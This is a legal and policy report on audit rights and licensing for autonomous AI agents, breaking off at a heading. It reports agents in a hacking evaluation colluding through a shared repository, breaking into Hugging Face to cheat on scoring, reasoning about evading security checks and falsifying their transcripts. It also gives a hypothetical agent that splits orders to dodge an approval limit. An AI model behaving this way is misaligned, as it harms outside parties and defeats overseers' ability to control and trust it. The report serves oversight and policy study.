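# Auditing autonomous AI agents and revoking the licences to run them

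## Agents, operators, audits and licences: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools and outside services, without a person approving each step. Meta's Muse, for example, renews car insurance, chases refunds and makes online purchases for its users. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that people downloaded Muse more than 10 million times between its American launch in September 2026 and its British launch that November. Because such agents spend money, send messages and change other people's records, lawyers and regulators have begun to discuss two legal powers over them. An audit right would let someone outside the responsible companies inspect an agent and the records of what it did. A licensing power would let a public authority decide who may run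 agents, and withdraw that permission when things go wrong.

### What makes a system an agent

Four British regulators coordinate on digital markets through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, Ofcom covers communications, the Information Commission's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers competition and consumer protection. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) defines agents as increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly affect real-world environments. By this definition, a chatbot that looks something up and reports the answer is still an assistant. An agent uses the answer in a loop, in which it plans a step, carries it out through other software, and plans again based on the result.

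The technical core of an agent is one or more AI models and the "scaffolding", the software that coordinates the data going in and out of them. Together they let the agent plan, remember earlier steps and call tools such as a payment service. Two agents can therefore share a model but differ greatly in what they can do. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar may embarrass its user, while one that has the same model and a company's bank credentials can empty an account. Inspecting the model alone would miss that difference.

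Other definitions have the same emphasis. The Chinese government's guidelines of May 2026, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, describe agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. In a report on agentic risk from an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) identify the ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

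The DRCF distinguishes five levels of AI autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An "operator" handles a bounded task from start to finish once someone has authorised it, such as submitting an expense claim. (Outside this scale, this report uses "operator" only for a person or a firm.) In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the two levels above them largely theoretical. That judgement already looks dated, because in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

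### The parties around an agent

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the parties. A catering company runs a purchasing agent. It rents access to a language model from a developer and has connected the agent to its stock records, its email and its bank's payment interface. Each night the agent compares the stock with the coming week's bookings, asks suppliers for prices, places orders and pays invoices. It may spend up to £5,000 on an order, and an employee has to approve anything larger.

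The developer is the company that trained the model. The catering company is the operator because it put the agent to work and set its permissions, including the £5,000 limit. The bank and the email service provide tools. The employee who tells the agent what to buy is its user. The roles are divided differently in a consumer product such as Muse, where the user is a private person and Meta both supplies the agent and decides what it may access.

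The remaining group is outsiders, who have not agreed to anything. A supplier may lose a customer because the agent misread a price list. People who write to the catering company have their messages read by software they have never heard of. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) raises this problem about any agent with access to an inbox.

In practice the chain is often longer, and between the developer and the operator may be a software company that builds the agent and sells it ready-made, which the DRCF calls a system provider. Bengio and colleagues also include cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability and security. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among the companies involved.

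The evidence is also divided. In the catering case, the developer may hold the text that went into and out of the model, the bank knows which payments arrived, and only the catering company knows what it meant the agent to buy, so nobody can reconstruct a bad purchase from one of these sources alone.

Companies also disagree about where their own responsibility ends. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how an organisation processes personal data. According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO has seen some developers argue that they are controllers only for initial development, maintenance and security, and that others are responsible for everything downstream. The ICO reads the term broadly and considers that whoever sets an agent's protocols, permissions and access controls may take on a controller's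 responsibilities. The catering company gave the agent access to its mailbox, so it would find it hard to deny that it fits this description. The developer might fit it too if it had determined how that access works.

### What counts as an audit

In an audit, someone who is not responsible for the agent examines whether the agent and the firms behind it met stated requirements, and then issues a reasoned finding. An audit right is an enforceable right to the access an audit needs. It is of little use unless another party has a duty to give that access.

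When a developer tests its own product, no outsider is involved. The testers work for the company that wants to release the product, and that company chooses what to test, when to stop and how much to publish. Such tests can still be excellent, and a sensible auditor will start from them.

Monitoring means watching continuously for events, such as a payment to an unknown account, without necessarily judging compliance. The operator usually does it, though a regulator can take part. When Muse launched in Britain, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO, according to The Legal 500. The arrangement may well prove useful, but it depends on Meta's agreement and so doesn't give the ICO a right to audit.

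A criminal investigation starts from the suspicion that a particular person has committed an offence. The police can search and seize, and the suspect can generally stay silent. An audit needs no suspicion, may be repeated routinely every year, and depends on the cooperation of the party being audited. Lawmakers have reason to keep the two separate, because a company that must hand over everything to an auditor will ask what happens if the auditor passes it to a prosecutor.

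Regulators also separate routine oversight from formal investigation, even in non-criminal matters. The ICO ran a two-year supervision programme for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many agents run. It chose 11 developers based on their likelihood of non-compliance, share of the British market and use of higher-risk training data. Ten made or promised changes, including clearer information for the public and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO paused its engagement with the eleventh, X.AI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. It separately asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent agent tests. The supervision programme comes closest to an audit in the sense used here, because an outside body compared the developers' conduct with legal requirements and published a report.

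### What counts as a licence

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. It usually carries conditions. Suspension withdraws the permission temporarily, and the authority can restore it when the holder meets stated conditions. Revocation ends the permission, and the holder has to apply again.

Registration is one of several arrangements that resemble licensing, but it only puts an entry on a list. Estonia has drafted a law under which a person could register a single "agent code", so that public and private information systems can distinguish the person's own actions from those of a program acting for them. UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents* reports heavy objections. Cybernetica, which helped build the country's e-government systems, submitted 11 pages of comments and argued that agents need authentication as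 strong as an identity card's. An industry association complained that the draft leaves liability unclear. Even a much better version would show only whose agent it is, because no official would have judged whether the agent is fit to act.

In certification, an assessor judges whether a product meets a standard and attests that it does, and buyers can take the certificate into account. China's guidelines encourage third-party testing of agents and mutual recognition of the results, partly to help users choose. Selling an uncertified product is generally lawful. If a statute forbids it, the certificate is effectively a licence.

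In the software trade, a "licence" usually means a contract. The catering company has one with its developer, who can end it under its terms. The agent would then stop working, as it would if a regulator had intervened, but no public authority would have made a finding, and the company could sign up with a competitor the same day. These contracts also affect oversight because a supplier with a general right to update its service can change what an agent is able to do after the customer has checked it. The Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that is happy for an agent to look up the status of an order but wants to assess separately a feature that requests refunds.

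Export licences cover a different activity, sending technology abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that a recent Chinese proposal would add 23 AI technologies, including agents, to the country's export-control list. Chinese companies would need permission to export covered technology, and deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export. The proposal would not require operators to get permission to run agents within China.

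### Why the two powers belong together

Suppose the purchasing agent begins to split £12,000 orders into three parts, so that each stays under the £5,000 limit and no employee has to approve it. An auditor discovers this and reports it. If the finding can have no consequences, the catering company would have to pay for a repair but would lose nothing by delaying it, so a company under pressure will put it off.

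If a regulator revoked permission without an audit, it would have to act on complaints and press reports. From these it could hardly tell whether the fault lay in the model, in the way the company wrote the limit, or in a bank interface that accepted three payments to one supplier within a minute. It might well punish the wrong party, and a court reviewing the decision would have little evidence to examine.

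The connection is looser than these two cases suggest. Audits can lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and regulators often get changes by asking. The CMA persuaded Meta to amend Muse's consumer terms through discussion. But regulators who ask tend to have sanctions they could use. In September 2026 TikTok withdrew two appeals and accepted a £12.7 million fine that the ICO had imposed in 2023. An audit right therefore needs some sanction behind it, but whether that sanction has to be revocation is a harder question. Authorities can also act without a licensing scheme, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows.

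### The law in December 2026

British regulators have said clearly that organisations remain responsible for the AI agents they use. In March the DRCF stated that autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law, although the statement appeared in a foresight paper that says it is not policy. The ICO made the same point itself in October, when its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Karen Croxson of the CMA has also said that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. The DRCF's four member regulators then set out how existing law applies to personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

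This removes a defence but does not divide responsibility among the companies in a chain. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes the regulators' finding that accountability is harder to determine when several agents are involved. Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says that firms developing, deploying or integrating consumer agents must be able to demonstrate compliance on an ongoing basis, and promises guidance for spring 2027.

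Operators may be responsible for their agents under general law, but Britain, China and Singapore do not require a licence to run a general-purpose agent as such. China comes closest to requiring one. Under its May guidelines, the authorities are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls there. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. They mention a registration platform for agents only as something to explore. A hospital's diagnostic agent may therefore need something close to a permit, while the catering company's agent probably would not.

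China is planning further rules. Its five-year plan to 2030 calls for specific rules on agents and for identity standards, but does not yet prescribe how to establish an agent's authority to act for its user, as Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out. In the meantime, 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a self-regulation pact in November that includes risk assessment and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) describes the pact's eight measures, all of them voluntary.

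Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It gives organisations voluntary guidance and does not set up a permit scheme. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, calls Singapore's approach bottom-up and China's top-down.

Britain requires licences for some of the things agents do. On 24 November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page setting out what it expects of banks, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026), a licence may be needed when an agent goes beyond giving information and starts moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice,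 and calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company. Meta has therefore limited the British version of Muse, which, unlike the American version, cannot see bank balances, investments or mortgages. Meta intends to connect it to British banking services only after obtaining any licences it needs.

The FCA is content with this arrangement for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the priority was to use existing powers to the full (The Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Of the 105 supervised firms that completed a full survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out.

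Because the catering company is buying food for itself, it probably needs no permission from the FCA. Its bank already has permission and remains fully responsible for its own compliance. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA has asked every such firm whether it should accept payments on an agent's instruction at all. If the company began to offer its agent to other caterers and move their money, it might need its own authorisation. If the FCA later withdrew that authorisation, the company would have to stop handling its customers' payments, but the agent could still compare prices and place orders.

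## The right to audit: its parts and its legal sources

A law that only allowed someone to "inspect" an AI agent would leave open nearly everything the two sides would later argue about. The law must first specify who holds the right to audit and who has to give access. Suppose a catering company's agent split a £12,000 order into three, and someone wants to know why. The right could belong to a regulator, a customer, a supplier who lost money, or an auditor whom one of them appoints. The developer, the bank and the caterer each hold part of the evidence, so requiring only one of them to give access would not be enough.

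The right must also have an object, meaning what the audit may cover. Permission to read a month of logs does not include permission to run the agent on invented invoices, question the employee who set the £5,000 limit, or examine how the developer trained the model. The right also needs a trigger that allows an audit to start, which may be a set date, an accident, a complaint or a written request. A badly chosen trigger can make the right unusable. If the holder must first show that the agent broke a rule, the holder needs the evidence that the audit was supposed to produce.

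Control over the questions and over publication can matter as much as access. A company that helped write the questions can hand over every document an auditor asks for and still keep the auditor away from an awkward subject. If it can also edit the report, outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. Finally, a refusal to cooperate must have a consequence, whether a fine, a court order, the end of a contract, the loss of a licence, or a presumption in a later lawsuit that the missing records would have helped the other side.

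### Invitation, contract, statute and licence condition

When a company invites outside auditors, it chooses them, agrees on the questions with them, and can end the audit whenever it likes. Such audits are quick to arrange and can examine matters that no law covers.

A contract turns the invitation into a promise that a court can enforce. But it helps only the parties to it, and only a customer with bargaining power is likely to get good terms. A large bank can insist on inspecting its AI supplier, but the caterer has to accept the standard terms or go without the model. Legislators sometimes make up for this by requiring certain terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has done so for banks and insurers since January 2025. When they buy technology for critical or important functions, the contract must let them, an auditor they appoint and their supervisor inspect the supplier.

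A statute binds companies that never agreed to it, and Britain already has one that covers many agents. Under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can serve an assessment notice, which obliges an organisation to let the regulator examine how it handles personal data, on its premises if necessary. The organisation may appeal to a tribunal. The fine for refusing can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO's voluntary monitoring arrangement with Meta over Muse therefore has a compulsory power behind it, but that power extends only to personal data, so the ICO could not use it against an agent that overpays for flour without mishandling personal data.

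A regulator can make access a condition of a licence. An American airline must let the Federal Aviation Administration inspect it at any time or place, and if it withholds a required record, the agency can suspend its certificate for that reason alone. Nuclear plants must give government inspectors a rent-free office on site. In British finance, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA order a firm it has authorised to pay for a report by an outside expert whom the regulator approves. No such condition binds the caterer now, but if it obtained authorisation to move other companies' money, the FCA could send such an expert to examine its agent.

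### Claims by operators and by people who were harmed

Operators have a practical reason to want access to developers. If the purchasing agent starts splitting orders after the developer updates the model, the caterer has to answer to its bank and suppliers for behaviour it cannot explain. Two articles of the EU's AI Act help a little, but neither lets operators inspect a developer's work themselves. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document what the models can and cannot do for companies that build on them, and Article 89 lets those companies complain to the authorities about an infringement.

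Data protection law goes further, but only for personal data. When a developer processes such data on a customer's behalf, Article 28 of both the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a contract that lets the customer audit the developer or send an auditor. The caterer could use this right to check who had access to the mail in its inbox, but probably not to find out why the model produced three orders instead of one.

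Outsiders are often worse off, because they may not know whom to ask. Hugging Face found intruders in its systems, shut them out and disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In the five days between, Hugging Face could study the traces of more than 17,000 automated actions in its own systems (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*), but it had no one to send a demand to.

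Victims who know which company is responsible can sue it and use the court's procedure for exchanging evidence. This can produce internal emails and logs that no regulator has seen. But the procedure is slow and expensive, it covers only what is relevant to the dispute, and a settlement can end it before anyone else reads the documents.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some of these claimants. It applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a person with a plausible claim ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But the directive compensates only natural persons, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not rely on it.

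### The investigation at OpenAI

The most closely documented inspection of misbehaving agents so far was carried out by invitation. In July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored so they could cheat.

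On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such cases shortly before.

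OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the review period.

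The researchers received more evidence over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and then received about 200 more, but could not tell how much was missing. On 3 August they proposed a much broader collection, but offered to continue without it if their report could say that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI said that assembling everything would take substantially longer, and accepted the offer.

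The researchers then drew a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts the researchers had. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the researchers back to look at about 1,200 transcripts it had found with a simple search. This brought the collection to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers estimate that it captures a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

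METR had no right to any of those transcripts. Its only means of pressure was that it would have said publicly that they were missing. That seems to have been enough with a company that wanted a credible report, but it might not be with one that didn't.

Some limits remained to the end. The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not fetch it themselves. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to have the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

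OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the researchers had secured in advance the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. According to a statement at the start of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI did limit verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. It sent redactions and comments in several rounds, the last on 24 August. Two days later, the researchers and OpenAI published their separate reports simultaneously.

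METR had asked for more access than this at the end of July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the group wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators got nearly complete transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but no access to the main model or the training data.

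### Cooperation and compulsion

METR defends working this way partly because it is fast. Its researchers were inside OpenAI eight days after the company admitted responsibility, while OpenAI's own staff were still working out what had happened. The company raised its usage limits, answered questions and twice supplied data that wasn't in the plan. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and argues that developers will share less about such incidents if sharing gets them into trouble.

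In a footnote, METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The researchers stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the published record suggests they are wrong to. Still, the footnote is the critics' best evidence, and a similar admission from a financial auditor would alarm shareholders.

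One of those critics, the member of Congress Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI for the agents' logs on 10 August and did not get them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not a public release. He also complained that the investigators did not see all the agents' output, which is true but minor given how much they had seen by the end.

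Casar's letter makes a stronger point about the scope of the seven questions. It says that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let its evaluations continue both times. Both dates fall within the period METR was investigating, but whether OpenAI should have stopped was not one of the questions. Even with every log from those days, the researchers would have had no mandate to judge the company's reaction. The letter set a deadline of 15 September for full answers, but an individual member of Congress cannot enforce one because the power to issue subpoenas belongs to the committees.

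The public knows what went on inside OpenAI only because the company chose to disclose it. Nobody outside could have discovered the message board, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the six-day visit as the only external investigation of the breach. Fortune (2026) carried the broader complaint that the public knows of these hacking failures only through such disclosures, but that is not quite right about Hugging Face, which noticed and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it.

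Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises Arnold and Llerena's proposal for Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and can compel documents and testimony. The new body could open an investigation only after a defined trigger, and the investigation would be limited to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information and give a single agency priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once. The body could also work with groups such as METR.

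Investigators with the power to compel evidence would still need the company's cooperation. Even the NTSB relies on engineers from the aircraft manufacturers, who take part in its investigations under its direction. The agents at OpenAI wrote to each other in a dense private shorthand, and the researchers depended on OpenAI's staff to learn how the company had put the data together. A hostile company could comply fully with a subpoena by handing over more files than investigators could make sense of. But with subpoena power, an agency could have started its inquiry in May, asked what happened after the warning of 27 June, and published the answer without OpenAI's consent. METR's experience is good evidence that invitations can produce access, but it gives little reason to let the inspected company set the scope or edit the result.

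### The EU's powers over models

In the EU, the authorities can ask such questions without the company's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the whole system, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable facts about a model.

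If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission's scientific panel raises a formal alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. According to the European Commission's page *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

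An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how the Commission selects experts, how companies can respond to preliminary findings and see the case file, and how the Commission protects confidential information. The law firm CMS noted that the draft extended access to the infrastructure that hosts a model and to the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training.

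Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fine applies whether the developer breaks the substantive rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a measure under Article 93. On paper, therefore, a developer cannot save money by refusing access to hide a violation.

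These powers concern models and their developers, so an evaluation under Article 92 would not cover the permissions that the caterer gave its agent. When an agent's supplier also developed the model, as Meta did with Muse, Article 75 gives the AI Office supervision of the whole system. National authorities supervise other agents, with powers that depend on the level of risk the Act assigns to the use.

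The first serious test may come soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during tests with internet access. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that each company received two requests and that the answers arrived on 24 November. It also reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

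It is disputed whether the Act covers these events. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but maintains that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use.

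The argument works better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a public product, than for OpenAI's unreleased model, which the company described as a research model that it did not intend for production. METR attributes about 5% of the attacking agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on the unreleased model. Article 55 mentions development, but it binds only developers of models that meet the definition, and the definition contains the exemption. If the EU's courts read the exemption literally, the Commission could ask how OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol but would have no power to evaluate the model that did most of the damage. A literal reading would also give companies a reason to keep their strongest models in-house. The courts therefore have a good reason to avoid it, though they may decide that only legislators can change the text.

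### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

American states mostly require developers to report rather than submit to inspection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Neither law gives officials a general power to enter a developer's offices and examine a model.

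Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Because these audits happen every year, nobody has to prove first that something went wrong. But an audit may take place long after an incident, when the agents' records are gone. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also impose audit duties.

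All three states use the same narrow definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

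Sources disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED said flatly that it did not, because California's law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Goyal and colleagues also conclude that the incident did not trigger the duty to report, while Arnold and Llerena consider the question arguable. Arnold and Llerena have the better reading of the evaluation exclusion, since it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack.

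When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's report at the end of August showed that agents often reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated security checks and had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, though mainly to fool the scoring program. This makes deception easier to establish and leaves catastrophic risk as the main obstacle. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If a 15-day period began then, it ended on 4 August, three weeks before outsiders could read the findings relevant to whether the duty existed.

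Even timely reports may contain little, because the state laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They would give agencies the power to investigate further and to revise the definition by regulation. They also criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of information about companies' internal use of models with other governments. A state agency could therefore learn something important to national security and be unable to tell the federal officials who could act on it.

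The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needs no AI law to investigate AI companies, because it has a much older power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). States can act similarly, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) records an official investigation by Alabama.

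With these demands the FTC chooses the questions and the dates, which METR could not do. But the demands have to relate to consumer protection, so the FTC can easily ask whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, and has a harder time justifying a general examination of how a model behaves. Documents and testimony are also a poor substitute for running the model. A company that resists can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it because it cannot punish the company itself.

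### When a business may see a judge before the inspector

That recourse to a court is close to a constitutional requirement. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applied it to routine inspections in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to any police officer on demand. Hoteliers who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it did not let hoteliers have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

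The Court required only modest changes. The city could still make hotels keep registers, and officers could demand them with an administrative subpoena, without a warrant based on suspicion of a crime. A hotelier who objected would have to challenge the subpoena before a judge, who might be an administrative one. Most hoteliers would presumably hand over the register. Applied to AI, this means that a statute could let an agency demand an agent's logs without any evidence of wrongdoing, provided that the company could challenge the demand before being penalized for refusing it.

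Inspectors who want to arrive unannounced have to rely on an exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles on the premises. He had neither. They searched the yard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

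AI developers would probably fall outside this exception today. The majority in *Patel* counted only four industries that the Court had placed in it: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. In 1978 the Court held that coverage by federal safety law did not by itself bring ordinary workplaces within the exception. A licensing scheme would help the government's case, since someone who takes out a firearms licence knows that inspections come with it. But a licence alone would not be enough, because Los Angeles hotels needed licences too, and the majority reasoned that if such general regulation sufficed, almost any business would qualify.

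The majority also observed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A government defending surprise inspections of frontier developers would surely quote that line and then describe the attack on Hugging Face. That would be a fair argument about danger, but the government's case would still be weak on history, because courts have usually applied the exception to trades with a long record of close supervision. A law that covered only frontier developers and limited inspections to stated records and systems would have a better chance of being upheld than one that let officials search any company running an agent.

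*Burger* also bears on the fear that an auditor's findings will reach a prosecutor. New York used what the inspection found to charge Burger with possessing stolen property, and the Court saw no constitutional problem in that. A legislature that wants developers to speak freely to inspectors would have to write protection against such use into the statute.

For agents, the greatest problem with prior review is delay, because records can be lost or altered in the meantime. At OpenAI, technical resets erased parts of the transcripts. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so METR could not rule out that they had altered the board. Even a company acting in good faith may have less to hand over after spending three weeks contesting a subpoena. In *Patel*, the Court allowed officers who reasonably suspect tampering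 to guard a hotel's register until the hearing. An audit statute could likewise require a developer to copy and lock the relevant records on the day the demand arrives, and let a judge decide later who may read them.

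## How much access to a model an audit needs

A developer that accepts an audit may still object to showing the auditor much of its model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any paying customer can. Grey-box access adds some internal scores, typically the probabilities the model gave to the words it could have written next. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the internal activity in its layers while it works out an answer.

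Black-box testing is good at measuring what a model does. An auditor who gives the catering company's model 1,000 invented invoices can count how many it would pay twice. But the count applies only to situations like those invoices, and the auditor has to trust that the answers came from the right model. Grey-box access can also show near misses. If the agent placed one large order, the probabilities could show that it came close to splitting it. With white-box access, an auditor can look for information missing from the answers and alter the model to see how its behaviour changes. However, activations are long lists of numbers, and the tools for interpreting them are sometimes wrong. The weights also don't contain the operator's instructions or spending limits.

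Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it allows meaningful tests while exposing little proprietary technology or private data. Other researchers consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. To decide how much more access to grant, Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the model complies with the law, and works out what evidence would overturn it. If a law put the burden of proof on the developer instead, the developer would have a reason to offer access.

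### What else an auditor needs

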